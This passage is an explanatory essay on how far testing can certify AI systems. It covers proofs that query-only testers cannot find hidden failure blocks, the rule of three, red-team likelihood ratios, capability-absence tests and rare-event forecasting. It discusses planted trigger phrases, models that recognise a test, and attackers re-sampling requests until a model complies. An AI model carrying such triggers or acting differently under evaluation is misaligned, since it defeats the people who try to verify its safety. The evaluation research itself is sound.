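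The person writing the proof can choose any convenient distribution, even if it does not match how often real systems have hidden failures.

### The proof

We read each input as a binary number from 0 to 2^n − 1 and let W = 2M + 1. The hard distribution begins with a fair coin flip. If it lands heads, the circuit never fails; if it lands tails, the circuit fails on a block of W consecutive numbers, with every possible starting number equally likely.

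So the number of failing inputs is either 0 or 2M + 1. An estimate within M of 0 is at most M, and an estimate within M of 2M + 1 is at least M + 1, so no single estimate is acceptable in both cases.

Take any deterministic tester with at most T queries. While every answer is a pass, the queries follow a fixed list. The block can start anywhere from 0 to 2^n − W, which makes 2^n − W + 1 possible starts. A given input lies in at most W of these blocks, and in fewer if it is near either end of the range. The probability that the list hits the block is therefore at most

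TW / (2^n − W + 1).

The proof that Wu and colleagues print has 2^n in the denominator, which makes the probability look slightly smaller than it can be. The conclusion survives the correction. If the tester makes at least one query, the theorem's condition implies that W is at most a quarter of 2^n, so there are more than ¾ × 2^n starting positions. The condition also makes TW at most ¼ × 2^n. The list therefore hits the block with probability less than 1/3 and misses it with probability greater than 2/3. (A tester who makes no queries always misses it.)

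After a clean run, the tester gives the same estimate whether the circuit is flawless or has a block that the list missed. If that estimate is greater than M, it is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. If it is M or less, it is wrong whenever the coin lands tails and the list misses the block, which happens with probability greater than 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Either way, the tester is wrong more than a third of the time. The printed version gets 3/8 here instead of 1/3, but the theorem only needs the error to exceed 1/3. By Yao's principle, the same limit applies to every randomised tester.

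Each of these circuits needs at most 2n gates. A comparator tests whether x is at least some fixed number a. It works upwards from the lowest bit, combining the result so far with the next bit of x. It uses an AND gate where a has a 1 and an OR gate where a has a 0, for a total of at most n − 1 gates. A second comparator of this kind tests whether x is at least a + W, and a NOT gate reverses its output. A final AND gate combines the two results, so the circuit outputs 1 exactly when x lies in the block.

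The proof puts the failures in a block because a circuit would generally need many more gates to pick them out if they were scattered at random.

### The numbers for 40-bit inputs

With n = 40, there are 2^40 inputs (about 1.1 trillion), and 80 gates are enough for any block. The theorem rules out every T up to 2^38/(2M + 1).

| Tolerated error M | Failing inputs in the block | Numbers of queries that are too few |
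|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | up to 274,877,906,944 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | up to 137,370,268 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,001 | up to 137,438 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,001 | up to 137 |

If the count has to be exact, about 2.7 × 10¹¹ queries, a quarter of all inputs, are too few. The earlier argument about a single failing input gives a stronger limit of half of all inputs, since a single input is a block of width 1 and its circuit is just as small.

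If the count may be off by 1,000, about 1.4 × 10⁸ queries are still too few. Yet 1,280 bits are enough to describe an 80-gate circuit, with two bits for each gate's type and seven for the source of each of its two inputs. The tester receives more than a hundred thousand times as many bits in answers and still cannot tell which case holds, because the answers are almost certainly all the same. Each pass rules out at most 2,001 of the trillion or so places where the block could start.

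The limit is close to the best possible for blocks of this width. A tester who knew that any failures must form a block of 2,001 could try every 2,001st input and be certain to hit any such block. That takes about 5.5 × 10⁸ queries, four times the number that the theorem rules out.

The bottom row of the table shows why the theorem does not conflict with ordinary sampling. An error of a billion inputs is only about 0.09 per cent of the domain, and a few hundred thousand random tests can estimate the share of failing inputs that accurately for any circuit. The theorem shows only that 137 tests are too few. Its limits become severe when the tolerated error is a tiny share of the domain, as it must be to certify that a system always follows a rule.

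A tester making a billion queries a second could try all 2^40 inputs in 18 minutes. But each extra bit doubles the limit. With 100-bit inputs, about twelve characters of text, and a tolerated error of 1,000, the theorem shows that about 1.6 × 10²⁶ queries are not enough, and making that many would take the same tester five billion years.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies only if the tester has nothing except query access. Real testers usually know more than that. Intel's engineers had the Pentium's design, and an AI company has its models' weights. The theorem sets no limit on what such people can learn. Torabi Dashti and Basin extend their own theory to testers with partial information about a system and find that this information can enlarge the set of requirements that tests can refute. Inspection has its own limits, such as those Rice's theorem sets for arbitrary programs,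 but these need separate proofs.

The proof also requires the model class to contain a flawless circuit and the circuits that fail on a block, but it uses no other fact about the class. A tester may object that no sensible designer would build a circuit that fails on exactly 2,001 consecutive numbers. If the tester can justify excluding such circuits, finite tests may be enough. For example, they are enough if the class contains only parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd, because a wrong parity function errs on half of all inputs.

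The argument still holds when the class is enlarged to include real systems, which are far more complicated than 80 gates. A guarantee for every member of the larger class would also cover the small circuits in it, so if no tester can provide the guarantee for the small circuits, no tester can provide it for the larger class.

Finally, the guarantee has to hold for every system in the class. The theorem already lets the tester be wrong a third of the time because of unlucky coin flips, but that is different from letting the tester be right about only most systems. An engineer might accept the latter, but a tester who always says "flawless" meets that standard wherever flawed systems are rare. The engineer then needs evidence that they are rare.

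### Are trained models like this?

The most serious objection is that nobody chooses a trained model to defeat a tester. Trained models' failures tend to come in recognisable groups. For example, the language models that Barman and colleagues tested got many long sums wrong, and anyone who tried some long sums would have noticed. A theorem about the worst circuit in a class may therefore have little bearing on the models that training produces.

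The small-circuit result answers part of this. Its circuits are tiny, and their failures form a simple pattern whose position is chosen at random before testing begins. Hiding a failure therefore requires neither a huge lookup table nor an opponent who knows the tester's queries. Rare failures can also arise without an opponent, as they did in the Pentium, though that was a designed chip and not a trained network.

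Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but they do not prove this. A proof would have to show that some class of transformers contains a flawless network and, for each possible block, a network that fails on it.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) fills the gap for one idealised class of transformers, those with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision. Pause tokens are filler symbols, such as "...", that give a transformer extra positions in which to compute. London and Kanade prove that with enough pause tokens, these transformers can compute exactly the functions in a class called AC⁰. AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits can compute when the longest path from input to output has a fixed length, the number of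 gates grows no faster than some power of n, and each gate may take any number of inputs. In their construction, two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates.

The comparators in the proof above are too deep for AC⁰ because they process one bit after another, but a shallower design exists. A number x is at least a if x has a 1 everywhere that a does. It is also at least a if x has a 1 at some place where a has a 0, and at every higher place where a has a 1. A layer of AND gates can check all these conditions at once, and a single OR gate can combine the results. These transformers can therefore compute every block pattern, and the impossibility proof applies to them unchanged.

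Even a very small transformer can respond to a rare condition. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can check whether two strings are identical, with a size that needs to grow only as the cube of the logarithm of the input's length. If the two strings have 100 bits each, random tests will almost never contain a matching pair. But a failure stays hidden only if the tester cannot guess which inputs trigger it, and a tester who thought of entering the same string twice would immediately find one triggered by a match.

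These results concern what transformers can compute when someone sets the weights by hand, and training may never produce such weights. Small details of the set-up can affect what a network learns. In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer transformers that processed their input from left to right learned parity when they had pause tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them.

The theorem leaves open how often training produces a hidden block. Suppose that a fraction p of the models from some training process fail on a block of 2,001 inputs out of 2^40, and the rest never fail. A tester makes 100 million different queries to one of these models, and all of them pass. If the model has a block, the queries had at most about an 18 per cent chance of hitting it, so the passes only slightly reduce the probability that it has one. If p is one in a thousand, that probability falls to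 about 0.8 in a thousand, and if p is one half, it falls to about 45 per cent. Whether the tester should trust the model therefore still depends almost entirely on p.

With 40-bit inputs, the tester could estimate p by testing a few thousand models from the same process, because the queries would hit some of the blocks unless p is very small. With 100-bit inputs, the chance of hitting a given block falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, so testing every model ever trained would almost certainly reveal no blocks. The tester would then have to estimate p another way, such as by inspecting the networks or using a well-supported theory of what training produces. If someone may have planted a trigger, p also depends on that person's intentions.

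## What a run of passed tests shows about failure rates

Random tests cannot rule out a single hidden failure, but they do limit how often a system can plausibly fail, whatever is inside it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on a random input from the stated distribution, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5 per cent chance:

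(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. If the true rate is higher, a clean run has less than a 5 per cent chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

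AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the exact 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 prompts. After 3 billion tests with no failures, the bound is about one in a billion.

The 95 per cent describes the method. A tester who always uses this formula will rarely report a bound below the true failure rate. The figure doesn't mean that this particular system's failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. That claim would require a prior over failure rates.

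If people use the system a billion times a day, the bound from 520 tests allows up to 5.7 million failures a day. The bound from 3 billion tests still allows an average of one a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. In general, to be 95 per cent confident that the expected number of failures over some period is below one, a tester needs to run about three times as many tests as there will be uses in that period, with no failures.

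### One failure in a billion hours

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. They calculate that this rate still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft also has many critical systems, they consider the target reasonable. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software if engineers treat every other risk quantitatively.

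By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Testing a single copy of the system for that long would take about 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

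Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayes' theorem. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester began with no idea of its failure rate. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

One way to get this formula is to treat all failure rates λ as equally plausible before the test. A program with rate λ runs for time t₀ without failure with probability e^(−λt₀), so after it passes the test, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Weighting each rate by its plausibility and averaging the chance of running for a further time t without failure gives the formula.

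If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion. Someone who starts with more confidence needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one example, a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 must have nearly that much confidence before the test begins.

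Engineers have tried several ways around the problem, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this method to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and as Littlewood and Strigini point out, the only apparent way to gain confidence that no fault was introduced is another long run without failures.

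A second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system's chance of failing within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², according to Butler and Finelli.

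Testers can't confirm independence at this level either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would predict, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran an experiment in which joint failures were common enough to count, with 27 versions of a program each processing a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

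Testing faster than real time can help if the system normally receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a tester would need only about 1.3 years to reach the first expected failure at their target failure rate. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

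Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had argued that each claim needs a certain amount of evidence, and that how much engineers can collect depends on the system.

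### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before putting them into general use.

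Driverless taxis have since covered almost the first of those distances while carrying passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

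The 275-million-mile figure applies only to a record without any deaths. With one fatal crash, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. The evidence on more common events is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the upper 95 per cent bound on Waymo's rate, about 2.9 per 100 million miles, is less than a seventh of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

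These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The company also kept changing its software during those miles, so the record combines many versions, and the newest has driven only some of the distance.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars have serious crashes much less often than human drivers do. It also shows that they are sometimes in serious crashes, although the company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

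### How much a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives a maximum plausible failure rate, but a tester may also want to know how strongly a run with no failures favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) answers this for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour as an attacker would.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model gives a harmful output with probability p per prompt, which is too high. Under the second, the probability is acceptable, and in Kaur's main examples it is p/2. After n independent prompts without a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

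Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

By Bayes' theorem, a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds of elevated risk to a tenth. The following ratios come from Kaur's formulas for 520 prompts:

| Elevated rate p | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If the more dangerous model fails 1 per cent of the time, passing every test is strong evidence that the system is the safer model, because the more dangerous one would probably have failed about five times. If the more dangerous model fails only once in 100,000 tests, both models would almost certainly pass every test, so the result barely changes the odds of which one is being tested.

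A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.13 per cent. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and it is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Kaur writes in the abstract that above this rate the clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure. This is easy to misread, because the clean result outweighs opposing evidence from a failure only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. Above 0.27 per cent, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the dangerous model would be expected to produce more than one.

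The comparison is also only about rates. Neither hypothesis is that the model never produces a harmful output, a claim that one failure is enough to refute. Kaur makes a similar point about testing whether a model can produce a certain output at all. A reproduced example is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

### The harm rate below which a benchmark is too small

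To decide whether a benchmark is large enough, a tester has to choose how much a clean result should change the odds. Kaur's loosest standard is that it should at least halve them. For a small harm rate p, this takes about 1.39/p prompts, which is 138 at 1 per cent, 1,386 at 0.1 per cent and 138,629 at 0.001 per cent.

In Kaur's theorem, informative evidence of safety means evidence that halves the odds. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, the theorem implies that no benchmark can provide such evidence for harm rates below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000.

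The boundary depends on the settings. A budget of 10 million prompts would lower it a hundredfold. Comparing the elevated rate with a rate of zero, instead of p/2, would lower it to about one in 144,000. Higher stakes raise it. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. A clean result must then cut the odds to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliably measured those rates.

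A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful also raises the measured rate, so a benchmark that was too small may become large enough. But the claim is then about a wider set of outputs.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

A few attempts by a skilled attacker may reveal more than thousands of benchmark prompts. Kaur extends the formula to cover this case. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure provokes harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent runs without harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

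In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is therefore about 0.11 times (0.1/0.9) as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence if dangerous models failed on 0.1 per cent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 per cent.

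If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of which kind the tester has. If the rates are 90 and 85 per cent, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign in the first example. The attack success rate that testers usually publish does not distinguish these cases, because it omits how the procedure performs on acceptable models.

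A tester can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. The estimates apply to a new model only if it responds to the procedure as the reference models did, and a model that recognises the test may not.

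Testers must also count trials correctly. If an expert sends a hundred messages, basing each on the previous reply, that is one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

### Eight test suites

Kaur then compares the sizes of eight published test suites with the sizes that different claims require. Kaur calculated this comparison from assumed harm rates and did not run the suites on any models.

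If a model has a harm rate of 1 per cent, a test suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of the model passing all of them below 5 per cent. Seven of the eight suites are that large. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a suite needs nearly 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. A model with that harm rate would pass every AdvBench prompt 59 per cent of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73 per cent of the time.

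Comparing the harm rates of two models takes many more prompts than bounding the rate of one. If a new model halves the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, a test with AdvBench has only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Even with the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, the chance is only 59 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

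Two of the suites do not really belong in this comparison. XSTest, the smallest, mainly checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim. Leaving them out does not change the conclusion that the suites are too small to test for rare harms.

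### Concluding that a capability is absent

AI companies and regulators often want to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this claim as a one-sided statistical test. The tester first sets a threshold p₀, such as success on 1 per cent of attempts. The tester may conclude that the model's true success rate is below p₀ only if a model with a true rate of p₀ would rarely score as low as the tested model did.

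With a threshold of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of error, 299 attempts without a success are enough. If the model succeeds once, the tester needs 473 attempts in total. A capability counts as absent if its success rate is below the threshold, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can correctly pass.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which recalculates the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. The stopping rule has to be part of the test from the start, because a tester who repeatedly applies a fixed-size test and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong too often.

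They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a company tests 20 capabilities with a 5 per cent chance of error on each, it may well clear at least one by mistake. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With 20 capabilities and a 1 per cent threshold, each capability then needs 597 clean attempts instead of 299.

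Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the negative findings they reported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more broadly that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower limit on how bad a model's behaviour could be.

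### Testing in several environments

A system's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs it receives. A company whose model serves customers in 50 countries may want a separate estimate for each, because a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one country. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests are needed to estimate the rate in each of m environments to within ε of its true value, when each environment has its own known distribution of inputs.

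If m environments have nothing in common, estimating each one's failure rate to within ε takes a number of tests at least proportional to m/ε², written Ω(m/ε²). Suppose each environment contains only one question, and a separate coin toss for each question decides whether the model fails on it with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. An estimate within ε of the truth would reveal how the coin landed. Distinguishing two probabilities this close takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², and the tester has to repeat them for each of the m questions because answers to one give no information about the others. For 50 environments and an error of 0.05, m/ε² is 20,000, compared with 400 for one environment. The true requirement is some constant multiple of these numbers. Wu and colleagues note that finding only the worst environment's failure rate is no easier.

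When the environments overlap, one test can provide information about several of them. The tester draws inputs from a single distribution q, chosen to cover them all. To estimate the failure rate in an environment with distribution p, the tester multiplies the result on each input z by the weight p(z)/q(z). An input that is twice as common in the environment as in the sample counts double, and one that never occurs there counts for nothing. On average, the weighted results equal the environment's failure rate:

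Σ q(z) × [p(z)/q(z)] × loss(z) = Σ p(z) × loss(z),

where loss(z) is the model's failure probability on input z.

Large weights make the estimate unstable, because a few inputs can dominate it. The χ² divergence measures this problem. It is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)². The χ²-radius V is the largest divergence for any environment when the tester has chosen q to make that largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

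(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate all m failure rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If all the environments are identical, V is 0. If they share no inputs, the best q samples them equally, each environment's own inputs get a weight of m, and V is m − 1, so no tests are saved. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 equally common topics and each country's customers ask about a different 500 of them. Sampling all the topics evenly gives every weight a value of 0 or 2, so V is at most 1, no matter how many countries there are. Adding countries then increases the number of tests needed only through the logarithm. Wu and colleagues show that this logarithmic increase is unavoidable for some families of environments.

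They also prove that the number of tests must be at least proportional to V/ε², provided that no environment gives too much extra weight to inputs that are very rare in the sample. Whether this lower bound holds without that condition is an open problem.

The method works for any model, but the tester has to know the environments' distributions well enough to calculate the weights. Even with perfect weights, the results are still averages. To certify a rule such as "always add correctly", a tester would have to treat each of the N possible inputs as a separate environment. V is then N − 1, and the number of tests needed is again at least proportional to N.

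### When the tests are not independent

All the bounds for a single distribution assume independent trials. Language model benchmarks can break this assumption when their prompts are variations on a few templates or when testers collect several responses to the same prompt.

For the first problem, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly n divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 153. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 2 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for exact work.

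The second problem is that many models' answers are partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely next word, although in practice its answers can still vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same harmful request. The rate of such flips was 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. An attacker can therefore repeat a request until the model complies.

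*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, all from 2024 or 2025, on about 90 safety prompts. At temperature 0, each model answered each prompt 100 times. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), gives a different number of prompts and reports a different effect of temperature. But it appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers are best treated as one piece of evidence.

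With three responses per prompt, 81.7 per cent of prompt-model combinations showed no failures. The failures were concentrated in a few combinations, and some prompts produced a failure all three times. With 100 responses per prompt, every model had fewer failure-free prompts.

That last result was almost inevitable, since a prompt that has already produced a failure can't become failure-free with more responses. If the tester draws prompts at random from real use and collects one response to each, the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, even if a few prompts cause nearly all failures. The result therefore doesn't mean that single responses underestimate the overall rate, contrary to what the companion paper suggests.

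Repeated responses to the same prompt may not count as separate trials, because failures may be concentrated in certain prompts. Suppose a tester draws 90 prompts at random from real use and collects 100 responses to each, and all 9,000 pass. If every prompt were equally likely to cause a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.033 per cent on the failure rate. But if some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, 99 of the 100 responses to each prompt add no information. The tester then has only 90 trials, and the bound is 3.3 per cent. The tester can't tell from the passes which case applies, so without further assumptions they can claim only the 3.3 per cent bound. To justify the 0.033 per cent bound, they could instead collect one response to each of 9,000 random prompts.

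Published results do not always make clear what the testers counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for which testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts. According to the report, four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts. But users receive responses, and the report does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate their share.

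Measured failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Broadwater found that Gemma 3N, a small Google model, produced harmful output in 5.4 per cent of responses, about four times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, Gemma's rate was 11 times that of GPT-OSS-20B. When gibberish counted as well, it was only 2.5 times as high, because GPT-OSS-20B produced much more gibberish.

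These experiments show that responses to the same prompt are not independent samples of everyday use. They do not test whether the responses are independent of one another once the prompt is fixed. Broadwater assumes they are, but warns that shared conditions on the company's servers could make the responses fail together, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the calculated one.

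## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Passing n random tests shows little about failures much rarer than one in n. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of one in a billion to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 10¹¹ ordinary samples, enough to see about a hundred failures. Other methods need fewer samples because they replace some of the testing with assumptions. A tester can extrapolate from near misses, search for failures and correct the estimate for the search, or model the numbers inside the network.

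### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both pass a single test although one has an elicitation probability of one in ten and the other one in ten billion. The method uses this difference, as follows:

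1. Draw some test queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p. A black-box tester can do this by collecting many answers to the same query. If the system also reports how probable each word was, the tester can directly calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line.
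5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A further calculation gives the chance of at least one failure among all n.

The main assumption is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a straight tail on this plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with how a model's error falls during training that the scores should be of the Gumbel type, but they do not prove it. They also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution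 as the test queries.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce a harmful behaviour. In most of the experiments, that behaviour was giving one specific harmful sentence.

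The straight-line forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, which implies that the rest were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When the tester used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight-line method forecast too low a figure, which is the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

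Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that a black-box tester could copy. They estimated elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Haiku by collecting at least 100 answers to each query and checking them for a keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger, which made them easier to forecast.

In other experiments, they forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 queries. That chance could be high even when every query had a low elicitation probability, because small risks add up. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because they also had to measure the true answer. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but did not test this.

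### How an isolated failure defeats the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million-prompt evaluation would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred.

For example, suppose a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of a million random queries to model A. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹⁰, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁹. Each further tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the magnitude of the exponent by a tenth, to 8.1, then 7.29, and so on. These points lie exactly on a straight line in the plot described above, so the method's main assumption holds perfectly for A.

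Model B has the same elicitation probabilities as A, except on queries that contain an odd trigger phrase. One query in a hundred million contains the phrase, and B gives a harmful answer to those queries 90 per cent of the time.

| One query in | Elicitation probability in A is at least | Elicitation probability in B is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
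| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

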